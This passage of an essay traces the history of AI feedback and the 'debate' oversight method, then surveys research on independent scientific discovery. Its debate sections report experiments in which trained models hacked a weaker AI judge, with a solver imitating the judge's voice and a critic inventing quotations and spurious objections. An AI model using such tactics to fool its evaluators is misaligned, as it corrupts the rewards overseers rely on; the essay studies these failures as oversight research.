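The designers' influence is more likely to show in the form of the technique, though written principles are less distinctive than they seem. Human raters had always needed instructions, and a model needs them too. Google wrote safety objectives for LaMDA, with no known designer on the project, before DeepMind wrote Sparrow's rules. AI feedback would have come with some written standard even without the designers.

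Anthropic added the idea that the public should be able to read the standard. *Constitutional AI* argued that developers cannot avoid choosing principles for an AI system, even if those principles remain hidden, and that nobody can make sense of tens of thousands of separate labels. It called its own 16 principles ad hoc and said a larger group of people should write future versions. A company that only wanted cheaper labels could have kept its instructions private. It would also more likely have started by replacing human labels for helpfulness, where most of the labels were needed. Anthropic kept those and replaced the ones for harm, though this choice was partly practical, because trying to provoke abusive replies is unpleasant work.

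The harder problem behind the 2018 designs is still open. Lambert describes how AI feedback has recently spread to tasks without checkable answers, where a model grades each response against a list of criteria. In August 2026, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote that RLAIF could become a dominant way to train models on such tasks, and that using each generation of models to judge the next would be a natural way to develop them. Christiano had described something similar to Kumar ten years earlier. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), the group trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. The rewards kept rising while the share of correct answers fell, because the model had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. Debate reduced this problem. A lab that adopted AI feedback only to save money would run into it too, and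 would have a commercial reason to fix it, since it also makes the model worse at its tasks.

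## Debate: a design whose authors reached the labs years before it worked

The form of debate that protected an AI judge in 2026 comes from a proposal Irving, Christiano and Amodei made in May 2018. Irving was later at DeepMind and Amodei at Anthropic, so debate had advocates as well placed as those of RLHF and AI feedback. Anthropic had trained assistants with both methods by the end of 2022. But when one of its researchers tried to train language models to debate in 2023, the judges of the debates did not become significantly more accurate.

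### The rules, and why a weak judge might be enough

RLHF needs a person who can recognize good behavior. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, looked for a way to train AI on questions where a wrong answer has a flaw too subtle for that person to notice. A second AI could point out the flaw. But it might also invent one, and then somebody has to explain what is wrong with the criticism. They turned this back-and-forth into a game:

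1. Two AI systems see the same question.
2. Each states an answer. They are free to agree.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the system that gave the most true and useful information.
5. One system's gain is the other's loss, and training makes both better at winning.

After training, users need only the answers from the second step. A reward model can decide most of the debates to save the judge's time.

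The paper's example is a question about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each debater makes the strongest reply it can find, so the judge hears only one line of argument out of all the possible ones, and nothing about beaches or the weather. If Alice then switches to Hawaii, she loses because she has given up on Alaska.

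The scheme depends on one assumption, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, both debaters do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can. Unlike a lawyer, neither has to defend a position it knows to be false.

Irving and his co-authors supported the idea with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. Replace the judge with a program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. On its own, H can solve the problems in the class P. If an AI proposes an answer and H only checks it, they can solve the problems in NP, such as very large sudokus, which are hard to fill in but easy to check. A second AI that attacks the answer adds another layer, and so does every further turn:

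$$\exists x_0 \, \forall x_1 \, \exists x_2 \cdots \; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots)$$

Here q is the question. One debater chooses x₀, x₂ and so on to make H output "yes", and the other chooses x₁, x₃ and so on to make it output "no". When the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of q, formulas like this can express every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. So if both debaters play perfectly, a judge that can only make quick checks can answer any question in PSPACE.

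For example, suppose Alice claims to know how many primes there are below 2²⁰ (a little over a million). She has to give a count for each half of the range, and the judge checks that the two counts add up to her total. If her total is wrong, at least one of the counts is wrong too, and Bob picks that half. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

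Irving and colleagues warned that this was only an analogy. The analogy assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who applies the rules without error. They worried that real judges would believe what they wanted to hear, since people tend to accept arguments for conclusions they already hold.

### An experiment with six pixels

In 2018 no AI could hold such a conversation. Irving and colleagues wrote that dialogue models were still far from human performance, so they tested the game on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network trained to guess a digit from four or six randomly chosen nonzero pixels. Two debaters who could see the whole image each named a digit, then took turns revealing pixels. They had to show each pixel truthfully but could choose misleading ones.

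The researchers made one debater honest and the other a liar. In one version the liar had to commit to a digit at the start. An image counted as a win for the honest debater only if it beat all nine possible lies.

| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest debater wins, liar uncommitted | Honest debater wins, liar committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

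Commitment made a large difference because a dishonest debater that cannot change its answer has fewer ways to avoid being caught. Moving second also helped the honest debater. With four pixels and no commitment, it won 68.4% of the time when it moved second and 51.0% when it moved first.

The debaters were search programs that ran 10,000 trial continuations before each move, with full access to the judge. They did not learn anything, so the experiment tested the game but not whether training could produce good players. Random pixels are also a weak baseline. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, a later reworking of the experiment, compares debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for its answer, and gives both the same budget for choosing what the judge sees.

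Irving and colleagues also tried a version with people, in which two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog and a judge did not. The debaters could say anything, and each could reveal one pixel. Lying was extremely difficult against an opponent who knew how to play. The trial was informal, though, and the researchers conceded that someone could accept that debate works for cats and dogs but doubt that it would work for complex moral questions.

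### Tests with stories and ready-made models

Because people could play the debaters, researchers could test debate with human judges without waiting for better models. In 2022 Parrish and colleagues did so with QuALITY, a set of hard reading-comprehension questions about long texts. Debates of one or two turns did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy. Since the debaters were human, this failure cannot be blamed on weak language models.

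Later experiments, which Julian Michael described in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, separated the expert and the judge more strictly. The debaters read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words. The judge did not, but could rely on any quotation the debaters showed because the system verified that it came from the story. There were two possible answers, so a judge who guessed would be right 50% of the time. The experiments again compared debate with consultancy, a stand-in for RLHF in which a single expert argued for an answer that was wrong half the time.

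With this set-up, Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that debates between skilled people helped the judge, but debates between copies of GPT-4 did not. In 2024 Khan and colleagues found that debates between language models did help, and that judges did better when the debaters were more persuasive. This was encouraging, because more persuasive debaters could instead have made the judges do worse.

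However, debate succeeded partly because the story was hidden from the judge. Debaters who quoted it were giving the judge new evidence, and debate's advantage shrank when the judge could read the story too. Also in 2024, Kenton and several of his later co-authors tested debate on mathematics, programming, logic and questions with images, where the judge was weaker than the debaters but often had the same information. Debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller on these tasks, and debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer alone.

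All these debaters were people or models that researchers had not trained to debate by reinforcement learning. Radhakrishnan's 2023 progress update from Anthropic describes the early attempt to train debaters that did not significantly help the judges. Arnesen, Rein and Michael reported the first success in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). They used QuALITY questions with two possible answers and told debaters which one to defend, so the wrong answer always had an advocate. Their success showed that training could make debates more informative, but a lab would also want to know whether debate makes the model itself better at answering questions.

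### DeepMind trains a solver and a critic

Kenton and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind in August 2026. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a high school competition. The model wrote a solution as the solver, then argued as the critic that the solution was wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model that wasn't trained during the experiment, read both and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. If the solver got six votes, its reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25.

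For comparison, the researchers trained the model with the judge but no critic, which is ordinary AI feedback, and with a program that had the correct answers. In the debate runs, they used the correct answers only to measure the results.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic (debate) | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the gap between training with a fallible judge and training with the correct answers:

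$$\frac{74.74 - 72.63}{77.30 - 72.63} \approx 0.45$$

Two points of accuracy is a small gain. The researchers calculated a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledged that this is too high because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. The figure is based on four runs with debate and three with the judge alone. There was only one run with correct answers.

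The difference after the peak matters more than those two points, because a lab that can't check answers doesn't know when to stop training. Without a critic, the solver learned to write passages in the voice of the judge, or of an opponent who found no mistakes. About 90% of its solutions contained such passages 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and the solver's accuracy fell. With a critic, the solver did not learn to do this, and its accuracy stayed near the peak.

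Debate training took longer, partly because only half of each batch trained the solver and partly because the researchers had to make each learning step four times smaller to keep the two roles stable. They also had to limit the critic's comments to 50, 100 or 150 words. In early trials the comments kept getting longer, and the critic soon won on almost every problem because the judge was biased toward long answers. The limits solved this, though a critic with 50 words may be unable to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them in some way.

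Even the restrained critic was not reliably honest. Its instructions were to confirm correct solutions, but it received more reward for attacking them, and late in training it rarely conceded that a solution was correct. Some of its objections identified steps the solver had skipped, while others were quibbles about the wording of the problem.

The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. The critic began to invent quotations, and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply brought its accuracy almost back to its level with the stronger judge and a single critique. With the stronger judge, a reply had made no difference. This is the study's best evidence for using several turns of debate instead of a single round of criticism.

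In a further test, a critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when it was rewarded for doing so correctly, but improved only slowly when it was rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The bottleneck was convincing the judge, since the critic could often tell that a solution was wrong. So the 2018 assumption holds only if the debater can find a refutation and the judge can recognize it.

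### Judges that believe the wrong critic

Wells, Velja and colleagues ran a similar experiment the same year with less success, reported in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*. They also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics with a weaker judge. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Their starting model could already solve most of the problems and judge most of the solutions, and Kenton and colleagues suspect that this is why the team limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens. The DeepMind model still had plenty of room to improve, which may partly explain the different results, but the two studies also used different models and problems.

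*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) looks for conditions under which a critic helps. The experiments paired a stronger debater with a weaker judge in five combinations, using ready-made models on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. In three combinations, debate improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points over consultancy, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. In the other two it had no effect. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and when the judge checked the criticism instead of just summarizing it. Neither condition held in the two combinations where debate had no effect, so these five combinations can't show which condition matters more.

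Elasky and colleagues also found that removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, and that a single critique gave most of the benefit with less computation. Debate with a single critique is close to what OpenAI did in 2022 and 2024, when it trained critics that had no opponent to answer. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* is more favorable to longer debates. The researchers selected the best of many responses instead of training the models, and extra rounds made the judge harder to exploit in settings where exploitation was a problem. Selecting better critiques as well as better answers made no measurable difference. At DeepMind, by contrast, debate with a critic that did not learn alongside the solver worked no better than the judge alone. The results may differ because selection and training put different amounts of pressure on the models.

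The newest evidence on judges is from October 2026. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments, with 507 people judging across the experiments. The share of correct judgments rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate. Consultancy did not help. When people judged in groups with weighted votes, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Results for weaker AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop was not statistically significant.

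The human judges were right 57.6% of the time on questions with two answers, so they were still often wrong. Carro and colleagues say the benefit carries over to related questions, but the change there, from 50.6% to 58.4%, could easily be chance. The experiment tests the main concern in the 2018 paper, people who begin with a false belief, and some of them changed their minds. It is less encouraging for labs that would like to replace those people with a cheap model. Kenton's group had success with a cheap judge, but on mathematics, where the judge's prior beliefs don't affect whether a step is correct.

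### Who kept the idea going

Most of these experiments build directly on the 2018 proposal. Samuel Bowman of New York University and Anthropic co-wrote the papers by Parrish, Michael and Khan. In his talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, he called his group's program a "fork" of a longer series of ideas, especially those in the paper by Irving, Christiano and Amodei, and said the group owed them "a big debt". Radhakrishnan also based his work at Anthropic on the proposal and on Bowman's program, and he thanked Irving, Leike and Jared Kaplan, among others.

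Irving kept working on the theory of debate, first at DeepMind and then at the UK government's AI Security Institute. He published new rules for it with Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras in 2023 and 2025, and *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) cites both sets of rules and the original game. Brown-Cohen also worked on DeepMind's experiments of 2024 and 2026. None of the three designers is an author of the 2026 training study, but Natasha Jaques is. OpenAI had borrowed her group's drift penalty for GPT-2 seven years earlier.

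The designers therefore had a large effect on research about debate but have had little visible effect on products so far. Neither DeepMind nor Anthropic reports in these studies that it has used debate to train a released model, and Kenton and colleagues call their results an encouraging early step.

Anthropic had a full method for AI feedback within two years of its founding. Its work on debate began with the same leadership, the same training software and many of the same colleagues, so a lack of support probably doesn't explain why debate progressed more slowly. Debate requires much more capable models. In AI feedback, a judge that follows a written rule only has to choose between two replies, whereas debate needs a critic that finds real errors, a judge that can follow the argument, and training that keeps either player from cheating. In the simple model of timing, R, the date when models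 are good enough, came years later for debate, and influence inside a lab does little to bring that date forward.

### Could the work have waited?

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano concedes that safety researchers could have waited. That concession applies to debate, one of the methods for which he had misjudged the necessary model size by about two orders of magnitude.

Later results support his view of the models. Although GPT-4 was much more capable than GPT-3, its debates still didn't help judges in 2023. But the proposal led to few wasted experiments, because Irving and colleagues knew that dialogue models weren't ready and used digits and human volunteers in their early tests instead.

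One could reply that the early years produced theory, which researchers can work out before any model can use it. Theorists soon began studying when honesty would win, for example in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019). In 2020 Beth Barnes, who had been working on debate with Christiano, described a serious flaw, the problem of obfuscated arguments. In the prime-counting example, Bob can point to the wrong half only if he knows the true counts. A dishonest debater could build a long argument containing a mistake that neither it nor an equally capable opponent can find. The honest debater would know that the conclusion was false but couldn't show where the argument went wrong.

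Irving, Brown-Cohen and Piliouras addressed this in two papers. Their 2023 rules let an honest debater win with a realistic amount of computing, even against an opponent with vastly more, but only on a limited class of problems. Their 2025 rules cover problems that can be divided into parts so that a small error in one part doesn't overturn the conclusion. The 2025 guarantee holds on average over many questions, and the honest debater may need a complicated strategy tailored to each opponent.

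*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removed both weaknesses in October. In one example, Alice defends a claim by saying that most papers on the subject support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and she says 66 of them support the claim. If there is no majority, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 statements are false. Bob can check one of the 66 at random and has about a one in four chance of finding a false one. If Alice says only 50 papers support the claim, a single false statement could change the result, and Bob might have to check all 50. The new rules let him object that her claim is too fragile, and then she loses.

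The same thing can happen at several levels, since each paper rests on claims of its own. If d is the number of levels and ρ measures how fragile Alice's arguments are (ρ = 4 for her 66 papers), Bob's chance of catching a false claim in one debate is at least

$$P \geq \frac{1}{\rho^{\,d}}$$

With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is one in 64. Repeating the debate a few hundred times would make him nearly certain to catch her, whereas checking every claim could mean checking 99³, almost a million. Li and colleagues also proved that no other rules can do fundamentally better if they treat human judgment as a black box that returns answers.

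This is real progress on a problem that Barnes found before anyone had a language model that could debate well, but the successful experiments have hardly used it. DeepMind's solver and critic play a simple version of the 2018 game, and Elasky and colleagues distinguish their set-up from the theoretical variants. Guan and Hou, in *When Debate Fails*, did train language models under the 2025 rules, on reasoning tasks with long texts. They matched the rewards carefully to the theory and still found misaligned incentives.

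The reply therefore works well for the 2018 paper, which took three people a limited amount of time and supplied the game that labs are now testing. Whether it works for the later theory depends on work nobody has done yet. If debate spreads only to mathematics and programming, a word limit and some patience may be enough, and the theorists could have waited until about 2023 without delaying anything. But Kenton and colleagues hope to use debate on "fuzzy tasks", which have no answer key. Obfuscated arguments would be much more dangerous there. Theorists took about five years to find rules that avoid them for a reasonably broad class of problems, and labs could not have made up that time by buying more chips.

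### Debate without a judge

In 2023 Du and colleagues proposed a method they also called debate, which was meant to improve factual accuracy and reasoning. Several copies of a language model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own, and the final answer comes from the group. Others have tried similar methods for translation and for grading texts. So once models could argue, an ordinary interest in accuracy was enough for researchers to try it.

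But this method has no weaker judge and no reward for winning, and it doesn't train the models, so it could not have replaced the 2018 game without substantial additions. It also may not have lasted long enough for researchers to make them, because Huang and colleagues found that on reasoning tasks it did no better than a majority vote among the same number of answers.

If labs had arrived at debate independently, they would more likely have started from the failure of AI judges. Once a lab trains models on a judge's scores, the models learn to fool the judge, and using another model to find fault with the answers is an obvious thing to try. Li and colleagues describe as debate-like a large-scale training effort for mathematics, published by Shao and colleagues in 2025, in which one model criticizes a proof and another criticizes the criticism. They don't say whether it drew on Irving's work.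 Much of the theory also had precedents. Computer scientists had studied alternating moves as a model of computation since 1981, and competing provers before a limited judge since 1997.

Arcadia Alignment expects labs to become more likely to train with methods like debate as tasks become too hard to supervise directly. If they do so in the next few years, they will have a tested game, a list of ways it fails and a body of theory, most of it from people who worked with the designers or read their work. Without the 2018 paper, a lab whose judge was being fooled would probably have thought of pairing a solver with a critic by about the same time. It is less clear who would have found the problem of obfuscated arguments, because a lab that only trains on problems with known answers could go a long time without noticing it.

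## What studies of other sciences say about ideas arriving anyway

The guess that some other lab would soon have paired a solver with a critic, or trained a chatbot on its raters' scores, draws on a general belief that someone will have an idea once the field is ready for it. Sociologists have collected evidence for this belief for about a century, mostly lists of discoveries that several people made separately. More recently, economists have studied what happens to a field when a leading scientist dies or moves to another country. The sociologists' evidence suggests that individuals are easy to replace, but the economists' results suggest that they are important, at least to the people around them.

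### Lists of simultaneous discoveries

Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 inventions that two or more people had made independently at about the same time. According to Kelly (2010), the two Columbia University sociologists searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901. Five men had a claim to the steamboat, and at least six claimed to have electrified the railroad. Ogburn and Thomas asked whether the electric railroad was inevitable once railroads and electric motors existed. They concluded that an invention becomes inevitable when its preconditions are in place and doesn't depend on any single inventor.

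The sociologist Robert Merton made the stronger claim that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", meaning discoveries that more than one scientist makes independently. In *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery* (1961), he argued that the discoveries made only once need explaining, whereas most people treat those as normal and simultaneous discoveries as curious coincidences. *Classics in Historiography of Science*, an essay on his work, repeats his example of Henry Cavendish. Many of Cavendish's discoveries stayed unknown, and other scientists later made them independently.

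In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. The knowledge and tools for RLHF existed by 2019. It is less clear that RLHF met the condition about attention, because its designers had supplied much of the interest in it.

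The lists also depend on how loosely one describes an invention. James Rumsey's steamboat of 1787 pushed a jet of water out of its stern, while Robert Fulton's of 1807 turned paddle wheels. Both were steamboats, but the machines were different, and Fulton could have heard of Rumsey's in the twenty years between them. Whether RLHF was invented more than once also depends on the description. Many groups independently taught machines from human feedback, but by September 2019 only OpenAI's team had reported tuning a large language model against a reward model.

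Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, tried to replace hand-made lists with citation data from over 40 million journal articles. They looked for papers that took the place of the work they had built on, using the index

$$D = \frac{N_i - N_j}{N_i + N_j + N_k}$$

Here N_i is the number of later papers that cite the new paper but none of its references, N_j the number that cite both, and N_k the number that cite only the references. If these are 60, 20 and 20, D is 0.4. The researchers selected 12,564 widely cited papers with D above 0.2. They counted papers that had displaced the same earlier paper as one multiple discovery. They concluded that breakthroughs come in multiples and that science would have advanced without its famous scientists, although people and funding affect how and when it advances.

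However, two papers can displace the same predecessor without containing the same discovery, and the index doesn't measure whether their authors worked independently. One of the study's examples pairs Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on DNA with Franklin and Gosling's. Watson and Crick had seen some of Franklin's X-ray results before they finished their model, so the two papers were hardly independent. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing are a better example. Each proved in the 1930s that no mechanical procedure can decide every question in formal logic. Church used a notation for functions, while Turing imagined a simple machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape. They reached the same conclusion but gave later researchers quite different things to build on.

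### The chance of a second discoverer

Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, pictured discovery as 1,000 blindfolded men reaching at random for 1,000 apples on a tree. About 368 apples attract no hand, 368 attract one, 184 attract two, and 80 attract three or more. Price and later the psychologist Dean Simonton used the Poisson distribution, which gives these proportions. If a discovery has on average μ independent discoverers, the probability that exactly k people make it is

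$$P(N = k) = \frac{e^{-\mu}\mu^k}{k!}$$

Discoveries that nobody made don't appear on any list. The useful figure is therefore the chance of a second discoverer given that there was at least one:

$$P(N \geq 2 \mid N \geq 1) = \frac{1 - e^{-\mu} - \mu e^{-\mu}}{1 - e^{-\mu}}$$

With μ = 1 this is 0.264 divided by 0.632, or about 42%.

| Average number of discoverers (μ) | Nobody makes the discovery | Exactly one person does | Second discoverer, given at least one |
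|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 30% | 23% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 42% |
| 2 | 14% | 27% | 69% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 84% |

Even with an average of two discoverers, nearly a third of the discoveries that people make have only one. So a lone discoverer is weak evidence that nobody else could have made the discovery.

The model assumes that every discovery has the same average number of discoverers, which is probably wrong. Li and colleagues found in four sets of data, including Merton's and Simonton's, that the number of discoverers has a much longer tail than a Poisson distribution would. One possible reason is that some ideas are far easier to reach than others. Suppose half of all ideas have an average of 0.1 discoverers and half have 1.9, which keeps the overall average at 1. A discovery from the harder half has a 5% chance of having a second discoverer, while one from the easier half has a 67%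 chance. Knowing the overall average doesn't help much unless you also know which half an idea belongs to.

Clancy concludes from the research in *How common is independent discovery?* that independent discovery is relatively common for ideas people know will be big, but less common for the rest. In 2018, few people outside the safety teams expected RLHF to be big, but after ChatGPT nearly everyone did. Other researchers may therefore have been less likely to develop RLHF independently when its designers started than they would have been by 2023.

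News also stops people from making a discovery again. The blog post *Busses come in threes, why do proofs come in twos?* (2011) models this for mathematical proofs. Let λ be the number of other researchers who would be expected to find the proof within a period T, and let u be the time it takes for news of the original proof to spread. Only a proof found within u counts as independent, and the chance of at least one is

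$$1 - e^{-\lambda u / T}$$

Suppose that, on average, two rivals would succeed within a year. If the news takes a year to spread, the chance of an independent second proof is 86%. (This is higher than the 69% in the table because λ leaves out the original discoverer.) If the news takes a month, the chance is only 15%, although the rivals are just as able. AI researchers usually post their papers online at once, so most people who would have rediscovered a published method read about it first. The shortage of independent RLHF systems after 2019 is therefore weaker evidence of the designers' importance.

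### How long the wait would be

For adoption by labs, the length of the delay matters more than whether a second discoverer would have appeared at all. If n groups work independently and each succeeds at a steady rate of r per year, the expected wait for the earliest success is

$$\frac{1}{nr} = \frac{1}{4 \times 0.10} = 2.5 \text{ years}$$

for four groups with a 10% yearly rate. A fifth group of equal ability would shorten the wait to two years, so removing one group out of five costs half a year on average. But averages hide a lot of luck here, since there is still a 14% chance that none of the four has succeeded after five years.

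Suppose, with invented rates, that four groups outside the designers' circle could each have built RLHF for a language model, and that each working independently would take ten years on average. The expected wait until the first one succeeds is two and a half years. If a popular product triples every group's rate, the wait falls to ten months. If the groups all need a language model that is two years away, the wait is four and a half years, and adding more groups can't shorten the first two. Those two years end at the readiness date in the simple model of timing. If all four groups would succeed or fail together, perhaps because they share a mistaken belief that human labels are too noisy, they count as one group, and the expected wait is ten years.

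The last case is a real possibility, since the eBay study and the work of Jaques and colleagues had both given researchers reasons to doubt human labels. Counting the research groups that worked on human feedback in 2019 therefore underestimates how long it would have taken one of them to replace OpenAI's team.

### When an eminent scientist dies

Lists of discoveries can't separate one person's effect from everything else that was going on. Sudden deaths come closer, because their timing is unrelated to the state of the research. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2010) studied 112 eminent American life scientists who died suddenly while still active. It followed 5,267 of their coauthors and compared them with similar researchers whose eminent coauthor had not died.

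After the star's death, the coauthors' output fell by 8.2%, weighting each paper by how often its journal is cited. Their output of papers written without the star fell by about 5%, so the loss of joint papers explains only part of the decline. Output didn't recover in later years. Most of the coauthors weren't actively working with the star at the time of the death, since their last joint paper was nine years old on average.

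The coauthors seem to have lost a source of ideas. Those whose topics overlapped most with the star's lost an estimated 17% of their output, compared with about 6% for the others. Coauthors at the star's institution did not lose more output than distant ones, and coauthors of stars with influence over research grants did not lose more than coauthors of other stars. This makes it less likely that the stars mattered mainly through money and connections, although Azoulay and colleagues could not rule out influence over journals.

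But a fall in the coauthors' output doesn't mean the field slowed down. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied whole areas of research around 452 eminent life scientists who died while active. For each paper from a scientist's last five years as head of a laboratory, an algorithm gathered articles on closely related subjects, regardless of who had written or cited them. This produced 3,076 small subfields, which the economists compared with 31,142 subfields of scientists who were still alive.

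Papers by the dead scientists' collaborators fell by 20.7%, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Within five years the rise made up for the fall. Most of the growth came from outsiders who had published little or nothing in the subfield, and their work was unusually good. Papers among the most-cited 1% increased by 38%, but those in the least-cited quarter did not increase. The newcomers worked on the subfield's main questions but drew mostly on earlier work from outside it.

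Few of the stars had formal power to keep these people out. Only three of the 452 had recently sat on a panel that judged grant applications, and another three had edited journals. Their reputations probably deterred people instead, because the growth was much larger in the subfields of the most-cited stars. Irving and Christiano's team may have discouraged rival projects at OpenAI in a similar way. Without that team, a newcomer might have worked on the same problem with different methods.

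But a death removes only the work that a scientist would still have done. The outsiders could still draw on the stars' earlier papers, methods and students. Studies of deaths therefore don't show what would have happened without RLHF's designers, because in that case the designers' early work would be missing too.

### Chemists who moved

*German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2013; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2014) studies the arrival of scientists rather than their loss. The Nazi government dismissed Jewish professors from German universities in 1933 and, after annexing Austria, from Austrian ones in 1938. Of 93 dismissed chemists, 26 later worked in the United States.

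The researchers counted patents by American inventors from 1920 to 1970 in 166 classes of technology, excluding the émigrés' own patents. At least one of the émigrés held a patent in 60 of these classes. The other 106 contained patents by other German or Austrian chemists and served as the comparison.

| Classes of technology | American patents per class and year before 1933 | From 1933 on |
|---|---|---|
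| With émigré patents | 149.3 | 287.3 |
| With patents by other German chemists only | 218.4 | 248.6 |

After adjusting for other differences between the classes, Moser and colleagues estimated that the émigrés had raised American patenting in their fields by 31%. Because the émigrés might have chosen fields that were about to grow anyway, the researchers also made an estimate using the fields in which dismissed chemists had patented before 1933, when none of them could have been planning around American prospects. That estimate was a 71% increase. The estimates became less precise when the researchers allowed for each class's own earlier trend, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

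The growth came mainly from inventors who were new to these fields. Americans already working in them did not become more productive. Most of the newcomers had never patented in any of the 166 classes, so the émigrés apparently drew more people into chemical invention.

This is the best parallel to Irving's move to DeepMind. American chemists could read German journals before 1933, just as DeepMind's researchers could read OpenAI's papers, yet a few arrivals seem to have changed what their new colleagues worked on. The study is weaker evidence on whether the world got the inventions sooner, because it counts only American patents, and Germany may have lost through the dismissals what the United States gained. Similarly, Irving's arrival could have changed DeepMind's timing and choice of task without making RLHF any more likely to exist.

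### Why AI labs are a harder case

Together, these studies make it plausible that someone else would have come up with RLHF's central idea, but that its date and the form it took at each lab depended on particular people. The studies can't be used to estimate how many months those people shifted the date, because the 8.2% and 31% are averages over thousands of coauthors and dozens of classes of technology, and individual cases varied widely. Only about five frontier labs could have adopted RLHF early, so one manager's decision at one of them could change the result.

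Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their findings on subfields to sciences organized differently, such as particle physics, where a few huge teams make up the field. Frontier AI looks more like particle physics than biomedicine. In 2020, an outsider needed OpenAI's permission to try a new idea for tuning GPT-3 on the model itself, whereas an outsider with a new idea about yeast can apply for a grant.

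The designers also chose their employers, whereas the chemists had to move because the Nazis dismissed them. The designers have no equivalent of the chemists' pre-1933 patents with which to correct for that choice.

Secrecy makes the comparison even harder, because economists can count papers and patents but not the methods a lab tries and abandons without telling anyone. OpenAI described its RLHF methods in detail up to 2022, then withheld most details of GPT-4's training. When labs keep methods secret, they should more often invent the same thing independently, because they learn about each other's work later. Researchers who change employers should also matter more, since they bring unpublished knowledge with them.

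The largest difference between AI and these other sciences may be speed. The coauthors' losses took three or four years to become statistically clear, and the émigrés' effect on American patents was largest in the 1950s and early 1960s. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than four years after GPT-2. A model that assumes the same rate of success every year fits this period badly, because each new language model made the same experiment easier for everyone.

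Short delays may also matter more in AI than they did in chemistry. GPT-4 came out about a year after the InstructGPT paper. If RLHF had come a year later, OpenAI might have had to release GPT-4 with only supervised fine-tuning and filters, or delay the release while its staff learned to use RLHF on a product for the first time.
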